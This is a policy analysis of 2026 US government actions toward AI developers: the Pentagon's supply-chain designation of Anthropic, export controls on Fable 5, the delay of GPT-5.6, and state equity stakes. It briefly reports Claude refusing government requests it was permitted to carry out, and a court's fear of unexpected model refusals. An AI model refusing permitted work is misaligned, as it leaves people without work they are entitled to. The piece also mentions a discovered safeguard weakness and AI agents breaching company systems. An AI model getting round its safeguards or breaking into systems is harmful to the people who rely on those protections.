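Anthropic challenged the second designation directly in the D.C. Circuit because the procurement act gives an excluded supplier 60 days to petition that court, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In April, a three-judge panel declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The United States had by then gone to war with Iran, and the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over military purchasing in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's record of the proceedings, *Anthropic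 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the decision, the majority held that the act does not require malice. The act lists "otherwise manipulate" as well as sabotage and malicious functions, and the judges took that phrase to cover changes a supplier makes without hostile intent. They reasoned that Anthropic had the means to manipulate the product because it trained Claude and could in theory supply updated versions, even though it could not access a model already in use.

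Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would use those means to make Claude refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. One such incident in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude.

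The majority excused the lack of advance warning on grounds of urgency, because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. On free speech, it agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected and that the designation had harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the statements and the designation, and concluded that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed.

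Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's concern about unexpected refusals deserves to be taken seriously on technical grounds. If a model refused one in 10,000 legitimate military requests, a test of 1,000 requests would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no refusals, but the model would still refuse about 100 times in a million requests. Testing before deployment, which Lin relied on, can't rule out behaviour that rare.

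But the same calculation applies to every developer's models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard to inspect. To single out Anthropic, it needed a reason to think that this particular company would train its models to refuse. Anthropic's openly stated objections are some evidence that it would, but much weaker evidence that it would do so secretly after signing a contract that said otherwise.

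### How both rulings can stand

The judgments concern separate designations under separate laws, and appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit could therefore uphold one designation without overruling her, and it noted that the statutes are worded differently.

Lin's ruling removed the government-wide order, the section 3252 designation and the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Associated Press reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for Defense Department work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that some contractors may have to identify where they use Claude in government work, report that use, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

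The two courts' accounts of Hegseth's motives are much harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation in both the sweeping announcements of 27 February and the section 3252 designation. The procurement act exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld was narrower than those announcements, but Hegseth made it on the same day as the section 3252 designation. He is unlikely to have been punishing speech under one statute and responding purely to a failed contract negotiation under the other.

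Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. In its petition, Anthropic warned that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The government answered on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360.

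Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected one because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The passage OpenAI published on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. After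 criticism, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety arrangements between OpenAI and the Pentagon "safety theater". OpenAI released only parts of the contract, so it is difficult to judge how firm its limits are.

Other developers also accepted lawful use as the standard. xAI agreed to it for classified work, according to press reports in February 2026. Google's classified agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", according to reports in April. It reportedly states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

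Anthropic's rivals obtained some language on the subjects that worried Anthropic, but as far as the public can tell, they gave up the power to forbid uses that the government considers legal. OpenAI kept continuing technical control over the systems around its models, which Anthropic did not have. On the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, that seems to give OpenAI a better opportunity to "manipulate" its product than Anthropic had with a finished model on somebody else's servers. Yet the Pentagon has not called OpenAI a supply-chain risk, which suggests that a supplier's attitude matters more than its technical access.

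### A supplier's veto and a buyer's punishment

The Pentagon's supporters argue that democratic control of the armed forces requires elected officials to decide how the military fights, because voters can remove those officials but have no say over the management of a software company. In their view, Congress and the courts set the legal limits, and a supplier that wants stricter ones can try to change the law. Someone also has to interpret a term such as "mass surveillance", possibly in an emergency. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander might reasonably see it as having to ask a private company for permission in the middle of an operation.

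The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers. A military system may combine products from ten companies, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, the system would be safe to use only for tasks that all ten allowed. Claude also reached the Pentagon inside other contractors' products, so cancelling Anthropic's agreement would not have removed it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that companies may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

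Michael made a more practical complaint on television on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The Pentagon has good reason to keep a product out of its supply chain if weapons makers can't use it for their main work. But according to the court record, Anthropic offered to drop all its restrictions except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, so Michael's description fits its earlier terms better than its final offer.

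These are good reasons for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and to tell its contractors not to put Claude into military systems, but they don't justify cutting off the Treasury's access to Claude or forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

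Anthropic's side of the argument is that a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin as saying in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". A supplier that states its restrictions before signing gives the customer a fair chance to refuse them. Treating that statement as a sign of likely sabotage rewards suppliers who keep their doubts to themselves, so the military would learn about those doubts later, if at all.

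The principle could apply beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection, or whether a cloud company would become one if it warned that it would cut off service unless the government paid. The majority's reading of "manipulate" may not cover these cases, since the act concerns interference with technology, but the cloud company's threat comes close.

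On balance, the Pentagon was entitled to insist on its clause and to exclude a supplier that would not sign. Its case for the supply-chain label is much weaker. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of a law about sabotage better than the majority's, and the ordinary rules for choosing, suspending and excluding contractors would have given the government most of what it legitimately needed. The strongest counterargument is that those rules may not let the government remove a product deep in a subcontractor's work quickly enough during a war. Lin thought the rules could deal with subcontractors, and found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon considered them inadequate.

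### Buying as a way of regulating

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 had some of the effects of a regulation. It set one condition for every company seeking to sell AI services to the Pentagon, and Congress did not have to vote on it. Unlike a regulation, it could not bind a developer that sold nothing to the military. The threat against Anthropic was an attempt to get around this limit by reaching the company's other customers.

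Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value. A government can therefore have far more power over a developer than its own spending would suggest, if it can make the developer's other customers choose between the developer and the government.

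The pressure had mixed results. Rivals agreed to the Pentagon's terms, though some might have done so anyway. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures since March, so this doesn't show that the threat was empty. Nobody has seen what a full boycott would do to a frontier developer, and a smaller company might not survive long enough to win in court.

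The government also held back because it needed Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used them in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and White House officials were discussing working with the company on it. Lin took this as proof that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. They may instead have distrusted the company but had no equally good replacement, in which case they couldn't fully carry out their threats without hurting the government itself.

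Purchasing is also a poor substitute for regulation because the Pentagon never had to show that an unrestricted model would be safe in an autonomous weapon, or that existing law was adequate for AI surveillance. It only had to find developers willing to sell without asking it to show either. Congress could settle both questions by writing limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. A restriction in one supplier's contract lasts only until the customer finds another supplier, which the Pentagon had done by the evening of 27 February.

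## Washington's vetting of model releases in 2026

Release vetting means that a government examines a model before its developer makes it widely available, whether or not a law requires it. While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over the use of Claude, other officials were helping decide when developers could release new models. No federal law requires developers to ask the government before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department caused Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and White House officials persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

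### A small testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the government's main point of contact for developers who want their models tested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it began in 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". It still mainly tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

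OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to testing in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so evaluators can measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations.

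This vetting depends on the developers' consent. CAISI can't demand access to a model or block its release, and Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests. CAISI is also vulnerable to political disputes. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to become director but lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

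CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. That is about 18 per cent of the $84 million a year that IFP estimates it needs to do its work under the administration's AI Action Plan. Even if CAISI spent its whole budget on the five developers, it would have only $3 million a year for each. The developers fill some of the gap. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI was testing GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for government testing. This help probably improves the tests, but it also makes CAISI rely on the companies it is judging.

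### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, consults other officials and uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no public threshold. It does not cover models that are dangerous only in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

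The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Partners get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer planning to supply its partners on 1 September could give officials access from 2 August and release the model to everyone in October. The order does not cover cases where officials find something alarming but the developer still wants to release the model.

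*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the lobbying firm BGR, found that a May draft allowed a longer period of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This keeps officials from using the section as a source of licensing power but doesn't ban licensing, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. A further clause prevents developers from suing the government to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law without violating the order, and it did so ten days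 later.

The Congressional Research Service saw other weaknesses. Developers can decline to take part, the secret criteria may be narrow, and 30 days may not be long enough to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Officials intervened in two releases that month, by very different means.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
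| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices and the Commerce Department |
| Means | An order requiring an export licence | A request |
| Legal authority claimed | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | None |
| Period | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first; selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | Partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government |
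| How it ended | Commerce lifted the requirement after Anthropic added a safeguard | OpenAI released the model after further tests and unspecified changes |

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards by trying to break them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

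Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a weakness in those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

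Commerce had used an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The new letter was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications.

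It isn't clear that using a model remotely is an export. The export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and, under the doctrine of "deemed exports", releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. A person who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the parameters stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. BIS also does not count the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The regulation Commerce cited was also an odd choice, because it concerns military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter restricted people of every foreign nationality. Commerce also cited a provision of the export act that allows interim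 controls on emerging technology.

Commerce could answer that access to a model's replies gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a reply might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a regulated hacking tool. That argument would better justify blocking particular replies than blocking all foreign users. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the question may remain open until the government uses this power again.

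The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details of the government's concern, and that anything users could get through the weakness was also available from other public models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests that supported the company's position, but Anthropic ran those tests itself. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's "own independent assessments" and named CAISI as the office that makes them.

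On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to powerful models and quick warnings about serious weaknesses. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back on the market the next day.

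Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate. The order may still have been justified, because strong safeguards can have one serious gap. But unless the danger was immediate, Commerce could have given Anthropic a written description of the problem and a few days to fix it, and might have obtained the same repair without cutting off every customer.

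### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time US officials had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the offices intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

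The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI executives quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* said the company sent the government a customer list and got feedback, but that they could not share how the White House was approving the names. OpenAI complied with the process but said it should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

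CAISI ran more tests, and on 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said in a television interview that the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model any safer.

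### The framework, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The framework required by the June order was due on 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was ready, but withheld the document, the testing metrics and the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House still had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

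Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer followed the process, how long the government kept a model or why a particular company became a trusted partner. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do well on a published test and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But the government could publish the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and any procedure for settling disagreements without revealing the tests.

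On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Neither the accord nor the appointment gives the government a new legal power to stop a release. That would take an act of Congress, so the Force would have to rely on powers that agencies already have, such as export controls. Clayton also has a conflict of roles, because he oversees intelligence agencies that want to use the most capable models themselves.

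### Testing a model and using it

The NSA both decides which models the framework covers and reportedly uses one of the most capable. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for future offensive operations. The reports are second-hand and concern a secretive agency, but they fit the government's stated policy. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff.

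An agency in this position might go easy on a developer whose model it depends on, but it might also be too strict about wider release. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a common type of router. The NSA could exploit the flaw abroad until the manufacturer repaired it, and the manufacturer would probably repair it sooner if its own engineers had the model. The NSA would then have a reason to want a long period of government access and a short list of trusted partners. But its duty to protect American networks would give it a reason to want the opposite, since American offices use the same router. No public evidence shows that either motive has affected a release decision.

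The order offers some protection by placing "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure on the government's early access. A developer could try to negotiate a rule letting officials test the model during the 30 days but not use it in operations. The framework is secret, so outsiders don't know whether it contains such a rule.

There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. Few other organisations know as much about how skilled attackers work, and the agency can learn things from using a model on real problems that it would miss in a standard test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that government agencies should make the final decision but objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends published criteria for trusted partners and independent assessment by government-funded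 research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres don't rely on the developers for money, but they work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the Pentagon, which is a major customer for the models.

CAISI needs developers to share their models voluntarily, sometimes without safeguards, but BIS, which is also part of the Commerce Department, can restrict those models. Developers may be less open with CAISI if they think the results could lead to an export order. Keeping the results from BIS would avoid this, but it would be hard to defend if CAISI had found a serious danger.

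### How voluntary is it?

After the reports that GPT-5.6 had been approved for release, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. But a week earlier, Lutnick had said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

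The White House was right that OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the delay as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. OpenAI began working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

Still, OpenAI had to consider what might happen if it refused. Agreeing delayed the general release by 13 days. If refusing risked an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's, agreeing made sense on days lost alone if OpenAI put the chance of a suspension above about 72 per cent. But when OpenAI decided, Anthropic's suspension had no end date, and withdrawing a model that customers already use does more damage than launching it late. For both reasons, even a small chance of an export order could have been enough to persuade OpenAI to wait.

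Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. When asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation around major launches. The Review calls this "state access without formal state control". The phrase describes the testing well but understates what happened to Fable 5, because the state controlled access to that model for 18 days.

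Anthropic's history with the administration also raises the question of whether officials treat developers equally. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had designated the company a supply-chain risk, celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But less than two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that their concern about cyber capabilities was genuine. Anthropic may have received an order and OpenAI a request because Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. The evidence doesn't establish that the order was retaliation, but the public has little reason to rule it out because the letter was secret and stated no standard.

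CAISI's routine testing is voluntary, since developers agreed to it before the June order and can decline. No law required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 either, but the company agreed to do so under pressure. This informality suits the administration, which can influence a release without taking responsibility for the model's safety. It also leaves a developer little to challenge in court, because courts generally review official decisions and a request may not count as one.

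Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A statute could at least require the government to decide by a deadline and to put its evidence in writing. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence when Commerce issued its order on 12 June.

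## The US government as a shareholder

The Commerce Department, which cut off access to Fable 5 under export law, also holds about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, the federal government's largest corporate stake. The government does not appear to own any part of a frontier AI developer. But on 5 June 2026, three days after signing the executive order on model testing, President Trump said his team would look into AI companies giving the public a stake, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake*. If the government held such a stake, it would profit from companies whose models its own officials examine.

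### Four ways to take a share

The Trump administration has used four instruments, which bring in different amounts of money and give different kinds of control.

| Instrument | Money for the state | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stake: part-ownership through shares | Dividends, and any gain or loss in the share price | Votes, unless the state signs them away; a board seat only if the company agrees | Intel |
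| Warrant: a right to buy shares later at a fixed price | A profit if the market price rises above the fixed price | None until the state buys the shares | Lithium Americas, a mining company |
| Golden share: a special share with a veto | Usually none | A veto over named decisions | U.S. Steel |
| Revenue share: a percentage of sales | A payment on every sale, even if the company makes a loss | None of its own; the state's power comes from the licence to sell | Nvidia's chip sales to China |

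Suppose a company has $10 billion in sales, $500 million in profit and a market value of $20 billion. A 10 per cent stake would be worth $2 billion and bring in $50 million a year if the company paid out all its profit. A warrant for a tenth of the shares at today's price would bring in nothing at first, but about $2 billion if the share price doubled. A 15 per cent share of revenue would bring in $1.5 billion a year, three times the company's profit, so only a very profitable business could afford it.

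The golden share would bring in no money, but it can give the government the most control. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It covers decisions such as moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The administration used it in 2025 to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois, according to *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026). Lincicome works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes these deals.

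### Intel: shares for money already promised

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to make chips in the United States. The Biden administration awarded Intel nearly $8 billion under the act, but Intel had received only $2.2 billion by August 2025. Intel had lost $19 billion in 2024 and repeatedly delayed a factory in Ohio.

That month Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later the two men met at the White House, and Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government 10 per cent of the company. According to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025), Trump told reporters that Tan had walked in "wanting to keep his job".

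Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms. The government would pay Intel $8.87 billion that it had already awarded the company, made up of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. In return, the Commerce Department would get up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. It received 274.6 million when the deal closed on 27 August. The other 158.7 million are held in escrow until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money.

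The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters such as a proposal to end Intel's relationship with the government. It also has a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51 per cent. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the foundry, because issuing so many cheap shares would reduce the value of everyone else's.

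The government gave up much of its power as a funder in exchange. In a second *Form 8-K* (2025), Intel reported that the Commerce Department had dropped the construction milestones attached to the grants and its claim to a percentage of the cash from very profitable projects. Intel still can't spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the deal probably complies with the text of the CHIPS Act but goes against its purpose, which was to produce factories. In the government's defence, Intel might have missed the milestones anyway, and demanding money back from a struggling manufacturer would not have produced factories.

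A clause about the escrowed shares shows how the government's roles as funder and shareholder can conflict. If the Secure Enclave money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. Paying $20 each for all 158.7 million shares is the better deal only when Intel trades above $40. Below that price, the government would make more by withholding the money and taking 79.4 million free shares, which is an odd incentive for an agency paying for secure military chips. There is no sign that the government has considered this.

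So far the investment has made a large gain on paper. According to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026), the stake was worth $42 billion in July 2026. That is about $97 a share, nearly five times the purchase price. Lincicome points out that the share price then fell, and by August was almost 40 per cent below its June level. He also doubts that the government could sell without scaring off private investors. The agreement barred any sale for the first year and now allows sales only through broad public offerings.

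### Forty-one companies

Intel is the largest of many holdings. The government held stakes in 41 private businesses in early December 2026, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The number has grown quickly. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) counted direct stakes in 12 companies in February, and Cato's tally had reached 31 deals by August. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, 17 of them through the Commerce Department.

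These totals aren't strictly comparable, since one counts companies and another counts announced deals. They may also include stakes the government does not yet have. Roytburg notes that nine quantum-computing deals announced in one week were closer to preliminary terms than signed contracts. Most of the holdings are in mining, chips, quantum computing, nuclear power and defence manufacturing. For example, the government has about 2 per cent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and Lithium Americas gave it warrants for 5 per cent in return for a delay in loan payments.

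Congress has clearly authorised only one of the agencies involved to own shares. The Development Finance Corporation, which Congress created in 2018 to support projects abroad, may buy minority stakes. The CHIPS Act neither permits nor forbids owning shares, so the Commerce Department relies on its broad power to set the terms of financial assistance. Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress could later declare the deal void. Intel is unlikely to sue because it agreed to the deal, and Lawfare expects that other challengers, such as competitors or Intel's shareholders, would face procedural hurdles.

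The US government has owned shares before, usually during a crisis and with a vote in Congress. It took warrants in the carmaker Chrysler during a bailout in 1980 and sold them at a profit three years later. In the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund with its own inspector general and an oversight panel. No comparable body supervises the government's current shareholdings, and there is no single public list of them. Federal budget documents record share purchases as spending, so they don't show the rise in value of the Intel stake.

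### A cut of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Trump demanded 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from China, according to Semafor's *Intel shares jump after reports US govt may buy stake* (2025). Nvidia needs export licences to sell advanced AI chips there because the US government fears they will strengthen China's armed forces. In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from a more powerful chip, the H200. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 he ordered a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States, which they can do on their way from factories in Taiwan to customers in China.

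A revenue share creates a more direct conflict between the government's roles than a stake does. At 15 per cent, licensing $10 billion of chip sales would bring in $1.5 billion, and refusing the licences would bring in nothing. The payment doesn't make chips safer if they are too dangerous to sell to China, and if they are harmless, national security is no reason to restrict them. The best defence of the arrangement is that many chips fall between these extremes, and the payment compensates the public for a modest risk. But in that case, the officials who judge the risk should have no part in collecting the money.

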